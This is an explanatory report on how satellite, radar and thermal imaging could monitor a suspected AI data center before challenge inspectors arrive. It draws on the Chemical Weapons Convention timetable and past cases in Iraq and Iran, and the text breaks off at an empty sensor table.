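# Satellite and remote monitoring of a suspected AI data center before challenge inspectors arrive

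## What happens between the demand for an inspection and the inspectors' arrival?

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site where another treaty party suspects a violation. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Any member (the requesting state) can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty from The Hague, to send inspectors to a place on the territory of another member (the inspected state). Article IX requires the inspected state to let the inspectors in (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *CWC Treaty Article 09*).

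Notification is the moment the inspected state is told which site will be inspected, and the pre-arrival interval is the time from then until the inspectors reach the site's perimeter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, that interval can last two days, which is long enough to remove or hide a good deal of evidence. Anyone who wants to apply the same kind of inspection to AI needs to know how much of this activity satellites, aircraft and other remote sensors could record. No treaty yet provides for challenge inspections of AI data centers. If governments agreed to limit the training of AI models, or the number of advanced chips each of them may hold, they would face the same problem as the Convention's drafters and would probably start from the drafters' timetable.

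From the outside, an AI data center looks like a group of large warehouses with an industrial electricity supply. The halls hold rows of racks, steel cabinets full of servers containing the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The IT load is the electrical power this computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other overhead. Practically all of it turns into heat, which a cooling plant of pumps, chillers and fans, on the roof or beside the halls, moves to the outside air. A substation lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the buildings can use. Backup generators, usually diesel, supply power during outages, and some operators also generate their own power on site. Trucks deliver and remove equipment through loading docks.

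### The Convention's clock

The timetable is in Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Most deadlines are counted from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, the airport or border post where they enter the country.

The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a committee of member states. The request must name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the suspected violation, with the information behind the suspicion. The exact location can come later, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival. The requesting state gives the location as coordinates, to the nearest second if possible (about 30 metres north to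 south). If it can, it also supplies a diagram of the requested perimeter, the boundary it draws around the site. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence.

Once the team has landed, the inspected state has 24 hours to accept that perimeter or propose a larger one that contains it. Either way, it must bring the team to the site's edge within 36 hours of the landing, or within 24 if the site is a declared facility (one the state has already reported under the treaty). The two sides can negotiate the perimeter at the site for up to another 72 hours, after which the inspected state's version stands. The inspectors must therefore have access within the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after landing.

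The table shows the slowest lawful case, with the shortest notice that Part X permits.

| Hours after notification | Hours from arrival at the point of entry | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | The inspected state learns the location |
| 12 | 0 | The inspectors land |
| 24 | +12 | The inspected state must start logging vehicle exits |
| 36 | +24 | Latest arrival at the perimeter of a declared facility |
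| 48 | +36 | Latest arrival at the perimeter of an undeclared site; the inspectors start their own monitoring |
| 120 | +108 | Latest access within the requested perimeter |

For the first 24 hours after the demand, nobody is required to record which vehicles leave the site. Inspectors take 48 hours to begin watching an undeclared site in person, and five days may pass before they get inside.

Real intervals could be shorter or longer. If a cooperative government accepted the perimeter at once and drove the team straight from the airport, the interval would be 12 hours plus the drive. It could be longer because the Director-General must give at least 12 hours' notice before the team's planned arrival, and may give more. If the plane is late, the inspected state, which already knows the address, gets extra time.

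### Who watches the gate

Exit monitoring means recording, and where allowed inspecting, the vehicles that leave the perimeter. Under the Convention it has two stages, and the inspected state carries out the first. From hour 24 in the table, the state must collect "factual information" on every land, air and water vehicle that leaves, and give it to the inspectors when they reach the perimeter. This information can be traffic logs, photographs or video. Under Part X, the state may choose to let members of the inspection team do the recording instead.

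The weakness is that a cheating government keeps the log itself during this stage, and inspectors can't tell from the log alone whether a truck was left out or none came. Even a sparse outside record would therefore be useful. A single image of a truck at a loading dock at an hour when the log shows no traffic would give the inspectors something specific to ask about.

When the inspectors arrive, they take over monitoring the exits. They may identify the exits, keep their own logs, and photograph and film whatever leaves. They may also go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nobody is using another way out. They have the right to inspect departing vehicles under managed access, which is negotiated and sometimes partial so that the inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. If the state withholds full access to a vehicle, it must make every reasonable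 effort to show that the vehicle has nothing to do with the alleged violation. The two sides may also agree to use sensors and random checks. All of this takes place within a 50-metre-wide band outside the perimeter and may not unreasonably hamper the site's normal operation.

People leaving the site, and the personal passenger cars they leave in, are not subject to inspection. This exemption would matter more at a data center than at a chemical plant, because the equipment of a chemical weapons programme tends to be bulky. AI chips are small for their value, and storage drives are smaller still, so an ordinary car could carry away a meaningful amount of either. Staff could not empty a large data center this way in two days, but they could remove the few items that an inspector would most want to examine.

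The managed-access rules also carry over awkwardly to AI data centers. FAS's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, another copy of Part X, lists protective measures that include shrouding computers, logging off computer systems and turning off devices that display data. Computers are mostly irrelevant to inspecting a chemical plant, but they are what inspectors come to an AI data center to see. The Convention allows these protections only for matters unrelated to chemical weapons. An AI treaty would need an equally firm limit, or the inspected state could lawfully turn off the screens that inspectors need to see.

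### Three kinds of evasion

A violator could use the time in three broad ways, which differ greatly in how long they take and in what an outsider could notice.

If the violation is having too many chips, or chips of a forbidden type, the obvious way for the inspected party to hide it is to move them elsewhere. Staff would have to shut down the servers, disconnect power, network and often cooling pipes, and take the equipment to a dock for loading. This would require vehicles and people, probably in unusual numbers and at unusual hours. Removal is the only kind of evasion that exit monitoring does much to counter, and the only kind seriously constrained by the time before inspectors arrive. Cutting that time from 48 hours to 24 would make removal much harder.

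The operator could stop or change a workload, which is the job the computers are running, such as training a new model or answering users' questions with an existing one. If the violation is a forbidden training run, the operator can save its state, halt it with a command and resume it after the inspectors leave, all without moving anything by truck. But stopping a large run greatly reduces the computers' power use and leaves the cooling plant with less heat to remove. A sudden fall shortly after notification would be suspicious. A careful operator would therefore swap the forbidden job for a permitted one of similar intensity. The outward change might then be slight, and how slight it appeared would depend on the sensor.

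Finally, it could delete data or send it elsewhere over a fibre-optic cable. Most of the evidence of a forbidden run is in files: the model, the logs of what the machines did, the code and the training data. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second can send that in under three minutes. Wiping files changes the site's power draw too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Unless someone carries drives out of the building, cameras, radar and heat sensors would detect almost nothing, and the timetable could not plausibly be shortened enough to prevent the deletion or transfer.

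A competent violator would combine several ways of hiding the violation. It might leave every rack in place but replace the forbidden job with an innocuous one and remove the evidence from the logs before the inspectors arrive. Remote monitoring works best against evasion that is slow and involves moving heavy equipment. It probably can't settle the matter on its own, because it would miss changes to files.

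### The requesting state chooses the day

Before notification, the timing favors the requesting state, because it decides when to ask. It can confirm with the Director-General beforehand that OPCW staff are ready to act immediately. It also names the point of entry and can withhold the site's location until the last permitted hour. It might wait for a forecast of clear skies, or for a week when it believes a training run is halfway through and costly to interrupt.

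More important, the requesting state can start watching months earlier. Part of this work would fall to national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring systems, such as reconnaissance satellites, used without entering the other state's territory. Commercial images could supplement them. The number of chances the requesting state gets to image a site depends on the revisit time, the interval between one chance and the next. Ordinary cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from a moving platform, works at night and through cloud. Thermal infrared imaging captures the radiation that surfaces emit because of their temperature, so a warm cooling unit stands out from a cold one.

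The requesting state needs to monitor the site before notification so that it has a baseline, a record of ordinary activity against which to judge changes. If an image taken ten hours after notification shows six lorries at the loading docks, an analyst can conclude very little from it alone, since data centers receive deliveries all the time. But if the state has checked the docks a hundred times before and never counted more than two lorries, the six deserve an explanation. A drop in heat or power is likewise hard to interpret without earlier readings.

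Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the requesting state to refrain from unfounded requests and to provide all appropriate information on which its concern is based. The Director-General then passes the request to the inspected state, which learns the site's location and some of what raised suspicion. A government that learns its cooling towers attracted attention will presumably try to disguise them.

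### Nobody has used it

The challenge inspection procedure has very probably never been used. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirms that no member had requested one since the Convention entered into force. Official statements and press reports up to late November 2026 describe only milder steps, although none explicitly confirms that there has still been no request.

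Member states have raised suspicions without demanding a challenge inspection. The UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, from July 2025, refers to Article IX requests from Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau after the United States had determined that Sudan's government used chemical weapons. In March 2026 five European states sought clarification under Article IX, and Russia replied within eight days, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In September, The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026) pointed out that any member could demand a challenge inspection in Sudan. Two months later, the Director-General was still waiting for the findings of Sudan's own investigation, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny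 of army attacks* (2026).

The Sudanese case shows that an inspection can lose its surprise before any state demands it. Members had been putting formal questions to the government for more than sixteen months, and The National also cites newspaper investigations that said the army had tried to hide evidence of its actions. After that much correspondence, a rule about 12 hours' notice preserves very little surprise. A requesting state that wanted a baseline of undisturbed behaviour would have to collect it before the first diplomatic letter.

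It is also uncertain whether the OPCW could keep to the timetable. Its staff train for challenge inspections, and in May 2025 they practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But at the end of that month, 51 of the 193 members had not designated any point of entry, and only 51 had given the OPCW a permanent clearance number for non-scheduled aircraft. Funding has since become a problem too. In November 2026 the Russian state agency TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that about a quarter of the year's budget remained unpaid and that all divisions of the secretariat were to pause operational activities from the start of December. Any of these problems could delay a team, and a delay after notification would lengthen the period in which outsiders could observe the site only through remote sensors.

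## What has overhead imagery shown before inspectors arrived in past cases?

No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so the evidence has to come from other inspections, nearly all of them in Iraq or Iran. None is a perfect match, because Iraq in 1991 had just lost a war and had much less right to refuse than a treaty member would have, and the Iranian cases ran for months or years. But in most of these cases, a government knew that outsiders suspected a site, vehicles came and went, someone photographed the site from above, and people on the ground later checked the analysts' interpretations of the images.

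### Iraq, 1991: the buried discs

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction and the means of making them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, ran the nuclear inspections. A new body, the UN Special Commission, ran the others and designated suspect sites. Inspectors could in theory enter any facility and stop all movement in or out, but they had no armed escort and Iraqi security forces controlled where they went, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Jay Davis and David Kay. Davis was an accelerator expert on two of the IAEA's teams, and Kay led three.

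Overhead images had already misled analysts about Tarmiya, a large complex north of Baghdad. During the Gulf War, they thought it might be a missile factory or a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. An American plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which persuaded planners that the site was important, and large air raids destroyed it. The planners were right about its importance, but the first inspectors to walk through, in May 1991, could rule out both missiles and centrifuges.

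The electricity supply stood out to those inspectors. The IAEA's summary of its first two inspections, *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), puts the supply to Tarmiya's main building at more than 100 megawatts. Iraq said the building made transformers, but it had none of the metal-forming and coil-winding equipment that such a factory needs. At Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research centre, one bombed building had a 7.4-megawatt supply, also far too large for its stated purpose. By the time the second team came in June, Iraqi crews had levelled that building and another, with what the IAEA called inexplicable care.

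The overhead evidence came between the two visits. Immediately after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects outside Tuwaitha and taking them away, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Leslie Thorne had served on the IAEA team that organised the inspections. Davis and Kay report that during May and early June, observers saw Iraqis repeatedly bury, uncover and move large circular pieces near Tuwaitha and Tarmiya. The observers counted more than 20 of these objects on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks with boxed equipment under tarpaulins.

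The discs were magnet parts for electromagnetic isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. A machine called a calutron sends uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the lighter ions, the kind a bomb needs, more sharply so they can be collected separately. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* explains that American analysts had discounted the idea that Iraq would build calutrons, because the United States had used them in the 1940s and dropped them as inefficient. The analysts changed their minds after an Iraqi who said he was an electrical engineer on a huge calutron project defected during the first inspection, and after veterans of the American programme studied photographs that inspectors had taken inside Tarmiya. Without that help, analysts could have learned from the overhead images only that somebody was anxious to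 hide heavy round objects.

### Three days at the gate

By 22 June, at least some of the equipment was at an army barracks at Abu Gharaib, near Baghdad. Inspectors asked to enter on 23 June, but the Iraqis refused. The inspectors photographed boxed material through the fence and heard heavy machinery start up as they went around the outside to take more pictures. Iraq refused again on 25 June. When it let the team in on 26 June, the equipment was gone, as the United Nations' *UN Team Carries out Inspections* also records.

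The Security Council met that evening, after its members had received a briefing in the morning and seen some of the photographs. The American delegate said that equipment from an undeclared enrichment programme had been at the barracks before 22 June, and that crews had been removing it while officials kept the inspectors out. At one point the team had to stand aside to let heavy moving equipment in, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991).

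Iraq's ambassador said the inspectors had come during the Feast of the Sacrifice, when most officials were on holiday. He added that the officer in charge had no instructions to admit anyone, and that Baghdad could not easily reach the base because the war had destroyed the telephone network. He also asked why Iraq would have waited more than 80 days after the resolution if it had wanted to hide something. Most of this was plausible enough, and an image of trucks at a barracks could not refute it, though Britain's representative remarked that the holiday had not slowed down the people doing the removal. The argument about the delay was weaker, because the sightings from May suggested that Iraq had not waited.

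An American satellite had meanwhile tracked the discs to another camp, near Falluja. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992) describes it "filming" as cranes lifted them out of the sand and onto tank transporters. This probably dramatises several separate images, since a reconnaissance satellite in low orbit can't stay above one place. The newspaper's sequence also differs from Thorne's, in which the digging took place outside Tuwaitha weeks earlier. The speed at which the information travelled matters more than these details. Within hours, Washington had sent a coded message to Kay in Baghdad by way of Bahrain.

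Until then, the Iraqis had had at least six hours' notice of every attempt to inspect the equipment. On 28 June the team arrived at the Falluja camp unannounced. Guards refused entry but let some members climb a water tower inside the fence, from which they saw a convoy of about 100 trucks start up and leave by the back. The acting chief inspector asked for all movement to stop, but the Iraqis ignored him, according to the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1991). Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the camp, caught up with the convoy and photographed it while soldiers fired into the air. The Iraqis had been in such a hurry that several trucks had stalled and much of the cargo was only partly covered.

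When asked to produce the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one, and the inspectors spent two days establishing that the photographed items were not on it. The United Nations has a picture of inspectors examining one of the trucks, on which they found nothing suspicious. The team could show that these were the wrong vehicles because its own close-range photographs of the original convoy showed coils, magnet poles and vacuum chambers. It would have struggled to do so with only a satellite image of 100 vehicles.

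Iraq declared its enrichment programme on 7 July. It had buried most of the equipment in the desert after trying to blow some of it up, but the magnets were too thick to destroy. Most of the equipment on the convoy came from Tarmiya, where eight separators were running and 17 more were being assembled when the plant was bombed. Days before the declaration, IAEA inspectors had believed that Tarmiya had never operated and was still six to 18 months from starting. Two visits and a good deal of overhead photography had shown them what the plant was for, but they misjudged how far work there had progressed.

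The discs were also unusually easy to follow because the largest pole pieces were 4.5 metres across and a finished magnet weighed over 50 tons. Records were harder to track. The Iraqi bomb-design programme had been moving its records since inspections began, and almost every facility the inspectors entered was free of documents. A tip from intelligence sources led them to the records in central Baghdad in September. One of the buildings was across the street from hotels the teams had used for months. Documents also disappeared on a smaller scale in March 1996, when Iraq delayed access to a site by a day and the inspectors reported that all the important documents had gone, according to The Washington Institute. No satellite would have caught either removal, and the evidence of a forbidden training run is more like those documents than the magnets.

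### Aircraft working for the inspectors

After Falluja, the Special Commission wanted its own aerial imagery. *Aerial Surveillance Means* (2002), which appears to be Iraq's own account, reports that the Commission's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, told Iraq on 1 August 1991 that flights would begin whether or not it agreed, and that the first took place on 12 August. The aircraft was a U-2, an American high-altitude reconnaissance plane. Iraq objected, among other things, to who would hold the pictures. The Commission later added a French Mirage IV, which flew at medium altitude, and a small fleet of helicopters.

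Helicopters could watch a site while inspectors were on their way or waiting at the gate. Iraq evidently recognized this advantage. On 6 September 1991 it blocked the first team that intended to use helicopters, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that when German helicopters started flying the following month, they carried an Iraqi liaison officer and kept to set corridors over Baghdad. In September 1997 an Iraqi officer aboard one of the Commission's helicopters manhandled an inspector who was trying to photograph vehicles moving without permission inside a site due for inspection. A few days later, inspectors waiting outside another site filmed people carrying files about and burning documents. In both cases the observers were close by and watching at the right moment, whereas a satellite would have captured the activity only by luck.

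The flights could also stop when they were most needed. In early November 1997, during a dispute over American inspectors, the Commission postponed U-2 flights planned for the 5th and 7th so that UN envoys could negotiate in Baghdad. On the 6th, Iraq told the Security Council that it had moved equipment away from monitored sites, according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry. Iraq said it feared an American air attack and promised to return the items for inspection. The fear was reasonable, but moving equipment to protect it from bombs would look the same from above as moving it to hide it from inspectors, and governments would do both during a crisis. A review later that month asked for more aerial surveillance, including at night if possible.

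In the autumn of 1993, 85 inspectors spent a month searching more than 30 sites in Iraq for hidden missiles, using ground-penetrating radar mounted on helicopters, and found no prohibited weapons, according to a summary on vLex. At the time, this could have meant that Iraq had hidden them well, but what investigators learned after 2003 makes it more likely that there was little left to find.

In June 1998 the Commission's second chairman, Richard Butler, used U-2 photographs and documents to brief the Security Council on what diplomats called a pattern of concealment, the Jamestown Foundation reported. Inspections ended that December, and when they resumed four years later the argument over aircraft started again. Iraq asked for 48 hours' notice of each U-2 flight, along with its route, speed and altitude (Los Angeles Times, 2003). Two days would have been enough time to put trucks under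 cover. Iraq agreed to the flights on 10 February 2003, and the first took place a week later. The United States owned and flew the planes, but they carried UN markings and went where the inspectors directed them (UN News, *UN inspectors carry out first U-2 surveillance flights in Iraq*, 2003). The inspectors had argued that the flights could help prove or disprove American claims that Iraq was moving banned weapons. The United States had put those claims to the Security Council before the flights began, and the war started about a month after the first flight.

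### Iraq, 2002–2003: the trucks that misled

US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the Council on 5 February 2003. He said that on 25 November 2002, two days before inspections resumed, a line of trucks had appeared at a facility connected with biological weapons, something American analysts almost never saw there despite regular monitoring. He said that five cargo trucks and a crane had come to a missile site the same day, and that analysts had seen this kind of "housecleaning" at close to 30 sites.

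This seemed a good use of a baseline, since a long record of quiet was followed by a burst of traffic just before the inspectors came. But the Council saw only selected pictures and had to take the record of quiet on trust. The timing also left the reason for the traffic unclear, because a government expecting inspectors might remove weapons, remove legitimate military equipment, or simply tidy up.

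Powell's most specific claim concerned a depot at Al Musayyib. Jehl (2004) recalls in *Reading Satellite Photos, Then and Now* that Powell said Iraq had used the site for at least three years to pass chemical weapons on to the field, and that a photograph from May 2002 showed cargo vehicles and what he called a decontamination vehicle "associated with biological or chemical weapons activity". A second picture, from July, showed bulldozed ground with the topsoil removed, which Powell took as an attempt to destroy chemical evidence. Both pictures were taken several months before inspections resumed, so they could hardly have shown a last-minute clean-up.

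Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA in 1991 and now led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, answered on 14 February. He discussed only this case because his inspectors knew the site. He said it was a declared munitions depot that Iraq would certainly have expected them to visit, and that the two images were taken several weeks apart. The movement, he said, could just as easily have been routine as an attempt to remove banned munitions before an inspection. He was right that the images fitted both explanations, whatever the depot contained.

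It very probably contained no chemical weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and that there were no credible signs it had resumed production. In 2005, a US presidential commission on the intelligence failure reviewed the imagery and found that analysts had relied heavily on one type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons, though such a truck could also carry water or fight fires. American satellites had also begun to photograph the suspected sites much more often, so some of the apparent rise in activity may have come only from having more pictures.

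This second mistake would be easy to repeat at a data center. A requesting state would naturally order more images once it had decided to demand an inspection. If it photographed the loading docks once a week before notification and six times a day afterwards, it would see more trucks even if the traffic had not changed. It would have to compare trucks per image at similar times of day, rather than total sightings.

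James Clapper, who headed the American imagery agency at the time, still defended its work in October 2003 as "accurate and balanced". But he told The Washington Times (2003) that the photographs had not proved "what was going on inside of buildings". UNMOVIC (2004), the UN inspection body that Blix had led, reported that imagery gave its inspectors a site's status, layout and dimensions, but only the possible function of particular structures.

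### Iran: clearing a site over months

In Iran, analysts mostly had to interpret changes to the sites themselves, which are easier to see than trucks and last longer.

Lavizan-Shian, in Tehran, had housed a physics research centre with military links. Commercial images published in June 2004 showed buildings there in August 2003 and bare ground the following March. Iran had demolished everything and removed much of the soil. It told the IAEA that it was returning the land to the city, which owned it. Inspectors visited at the end of June 2004 and took soil and plant samples. The samples contained no nuclear material, but the IAEA cautioned that the clearance would have made any hard to detect. The first physical trace was a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA reported in 2006 finding elsewhere, on equipment that a former head of the centre had acquired. The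 IAEA concluded in 2022 that Iran had worked with undeclared uranium metal at the site in 2003.

Parchin, a large military complex south-east of Tehran, is the best-documented case. The IAEA had information that one building there had held a steel chamber for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons, and in early 2012 it asked to visit the building. Satellite images from the seven years before the request showed virtually no activity there, but images taken afterwards showed liquid running from the building, demolition of neighbouring structures, and earth-moving over a wide area.

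But the inspectors did not get samples from the building until September 2015, more than three and a half years after asking, and Iranian staff collected them while the IAEA monitored the procedure. By then the chamber was gone. The samples contained two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In its final assessment that December, the IAEA rejected Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals for explosives. The clean-up had still largely worked, even though satellites had recorded it very well. The IAEA said that the work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

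Iran failed to clear all traces of nuclear material from Turquzabad, a warehouse site on Tehran's outskirts. Israel's prime minister named it as a secret nuclear store in September 2018, and images from that year showed shipping containers disappearing from the yard. IAEA inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found particles of man-made uranium that Iran could not credibly explain. The agency later concluded that containers there had held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment, and that Iran had dismantled some in 2018 and taken others away intact. Even in this case, the most successful of those described here, inspectors learned about the site's past use but could not say where the intact containers had gone.

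### Fordow, June 2025

Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 19 June a commercial satellite photographed 16 cargo trucks on the road to Fordow's tunnel entrance. The next day most of them had moved about a kilometre away, while other trucks and bulldozers stood close to the entrances. American aircraft bombed the plant early on 22 June.

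Of all the cases, this one is closest in length to a treaty's pre-arrival interval. One explanation at the time was that Iran was removing its enriched uranium, and another was that it was filling the tunnels with earth to protect what was inside. Images taken after the attack showed soil blocking the entrances, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because trucks that brought in earth could have left with uranium. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. This material is compact enough that a few vehicles could have moved all of it.

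Iran had told the IAEA on 13 June that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, without giving details. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, later said that most of the stock was probably still at the known sites, much of it at Isfahan rather than at Fordow, where the trucks had been seen. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock for five months and had lost continuity of knowledge, meaning it could no longer trace the material from its last measurement. Although the inspectors knew Fordow well and had measured its contents for years, they could not tell from two days of sharp pictures what the trucks had carried.

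### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time available | Overhead images before access or attack | Prior knowledge of the site | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Gharaib and Falluja, 1991 | Three days of refusal, then a visit without notice | Number unpublished; sightings over several weeks | An earlier inspection, a defector, experts on the technology | Close-range photographs, Iraq's declaration, recovered magnets |
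| Al Musayyib, 2002 | No inspection pending | Two shown to the Council | A declared depot that US analysts suspected | None; later searches found no stockpile |
| Lavizan-Shian, 2003–2004 | Iran cleared it months before the visit | Two in the first publication | A research centre with military links | Particles on equipment found elsewhere |
| Parchin, 2012–2015 | Over three and a half years | Many, with a seven-year baseline | Information about a test chamber | Two particles, inconclusive |
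| Turquzabad, 2018–2019 | About five months from public accusation to samples | Several | Israeli intelligence | Uranium particles |
| Fordow, 2025 | About three days from first image to attack | Two days of published images | Years of regular inspection | None by November 2025 |

The number of images does little to explain whether analysts read them correctly. Al Musayyib and Lavizan-Shian each became public through a pair of pictures, but analysts were wrong about Al Musayyib and broadly right about Lavizan-Shian, because the Al Musayyib conclusion required more inference. At Lavizan-Shian they had to establish that buildings and soil were gone, which anyone could check. At Al Musayyib they inferred from an ordinary-looking truck the presence of a chemical weapon that nobody had seen. In 1991 analysts could follow the suspicious object itself, which was larger than most of the vehicles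 that might have hidden it. Servers fit inside a closed truck, so analysts watching a data center would usually have to infer the contents from the truck, as Powell's analysts did.

Prior knowledge helped only when it came from outside the pictures. The defector and the veterans of the calutron programme gave analysts an idea they had previously dismissed. If it was right, there would be magnets on the trucks, and inspectors went to check. In 2002, analysts were already sure that Iraq had chemical weapons. They used that belief to decide what an ambiguous vehicle was, then counted the vehicle as further evidence of the weapons. Blix, whose inspectors knew the depot, told the Council that the pictures also had an innocent explanation, but the United States did not withdraw its reading before the invasion.

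Longer delays before inspection produced better images but weaker evidence. Parchin had the fullest satellite record but one of the least conclusive inspections. At Falluja, the overhead images only showed inspectors where to go, but the inspectors acted on them within two days, arrived without warning, and left with proof. This suggests that an image is most useful to a challenge inspection if it reaches the team while there is still something to intercept. An image that only documents a removal after the fact can justify suspicion, but the inspected state can still offer its own explanation of what was on the trucks.

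The Iranian cases probably also make overhead monitoring look more effective than it would be for AI data centers. Uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can find months after the material has gone. A rack of chips leaves nothing comparable, apart perhaps from bolt holes, unused power connections and gaps in an inventory, which the operator could fill with other equipment. The table also includes only cases where somebody noticed something. It would not include a building that a government emptied between two satellite passes without anyone finding out, so the cases can't show how often overhead monitoring misses a removal.

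## How often can satellites see one site within two days?

The chance that satellites miss a removal depends largely on the length of the gaps between their passes. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 30 times in 48 hours, but only a few of those orbits bring it near any particular site, and cloud, darkness and poor viewing angles spoil some of those passes. The requesting state can usually expect several usable images of a data center before inspectors arrive, but it is much less likely to get one that shows a truck leaving.

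### From an order to a usable picture

Monitoring starts with tasking, which means instructing a satellite to photograph a particular place. This is necessary because high-resolution satellites cover only a small area at a time. Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, put six WorldView Legion satellites into orbit in 2024 and 2025. From 518 kilometres up, each one covers a strip only 10 kilometres wide when pointed straight down, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. Other customers may want the same satellite at the same moment, but the requesting state can place its orders early because it chooses the day of notification.

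Next, the satellite has to come within range. One orbit at that altitude takes about 95 minutes, and the Earth turns meanwhile, so the next track crosses the equator some 2,600 kilometres further west. Most high-resolution commercial satellites follow sun-synchronous orbits, which bring them over every latitude at roughly the same local time, around 10:30 in the morning, according to European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024). A fleet of them could therefore photograph a site several times in the morning and not again that day. Four of the six Legion satellites follow orbits tilted at 45 degrees to the equator, so they pass over sites between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south at varying times. They would not help monitor a data center in Finland, which is too far north.

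A satellite rarely passes directly over a site, so it usually has to photograph it at an angle, which makes the image less sharp. When a Legion satellite looks straight down, one pixel covers 34 centimetres of ground. At 45 degrees to the side, by simple geometry, a pixel covers about 50 by 78 centimetres. Buildings also block the view, so a pass can count as a revisit and still miss the part of the site that matters. At 45 degrees, a hall 15 metres high hides about 18 metres of ground on its far side, enough to conceal most of a lorry backed up to a loading dock.

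If the sky is clear and the sun is up, the satellite photographs the site and sends the image to the ground. Vantor advertises delivery in as little as 15 minutes. A person or a program then has to examine the image. Göttsche and Glaser (2021), in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that satellites now produce too many images for people to examine one at a time, and recommend software that flags changes for an analyst to check. But over two days, a small team could examine every image of a single data center as it arrived.

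### Cameras, radar and heat sensors

Pictures from ordinary optical cameras are the easiest to interpret. Vantor's images have a resolution of 30 to 40 centimetres, according to Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026). At 30 centimetres, a 16-metre truck is about 50 pixels long. Some government cameras are sharper. In 2019 President Trump published a classified picture of a failed Iranian missile launch. Outside analysts traced the picture to an American satellite, USA 224, and Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, put its resolution at 10 centimetres or better. But Göttsche and Glaser concluded in 2021 that frequent images matter more than further gains in sharpness. That seems right for a data center, because the servers would probably leave in closed trucks.

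Synthetic aperture radar can image a site at night and through most cloud because the satellite sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echoes. A computer combines echoes from many positions along the orbit, as if a single antenna several kilometres long had received them. Göttsche and Glaser list commercial radar satellites with resolutions down to 25 centimetres, although each image in these modes covers only a few kilometres. Metal objects such as vehicles and cranes show up well. Radar images are harder to read than photographs because tall structures appear to lean towards the satellite and cast radar shadows, but a computer can compare two images very precisely to detect whether an object has moved. Morić and Korda suggest watching a site continuously with radar and using a high-resolution camera when the weather permits.

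Thermal infrared sensors also work at night, but cloud blocks them. Their images are coarser, with pixels measured in metres rather than centimetres, so they suit roofs and cooling plants better than individual vehicles. They are also scarce. HotSat-2, a British satellite launched on 30 March 2026, is the second of a planned seven, according to *HOTSAT-2*, a page in the World Meteorological Organization's satellite database. It passes over at around noon and around midnight, but does not come close enough to image any given site every day. An analyst checking whether a data center's heat output changed after notification might therefore have only one or two HotSat-2 readings before inspectors arrive.

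Radar can also track moving vehicles, which the American military calls ground moving target indication. It relies on the Doppler effect, in which a truck driving towards the radar slightly raises the frequency of the echo and one driving away lowers it. Vehicles appear as moving dots on a map, with little other detail, and a dot disappears if its truck stops. This would still be the best data to compare with the inspected state's log of vehicle exits, because it could show that something left through a gate at a particular minute.

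| Sensor | Finest resolution on public record | Works at night | Works through cloud | How often it can cover one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
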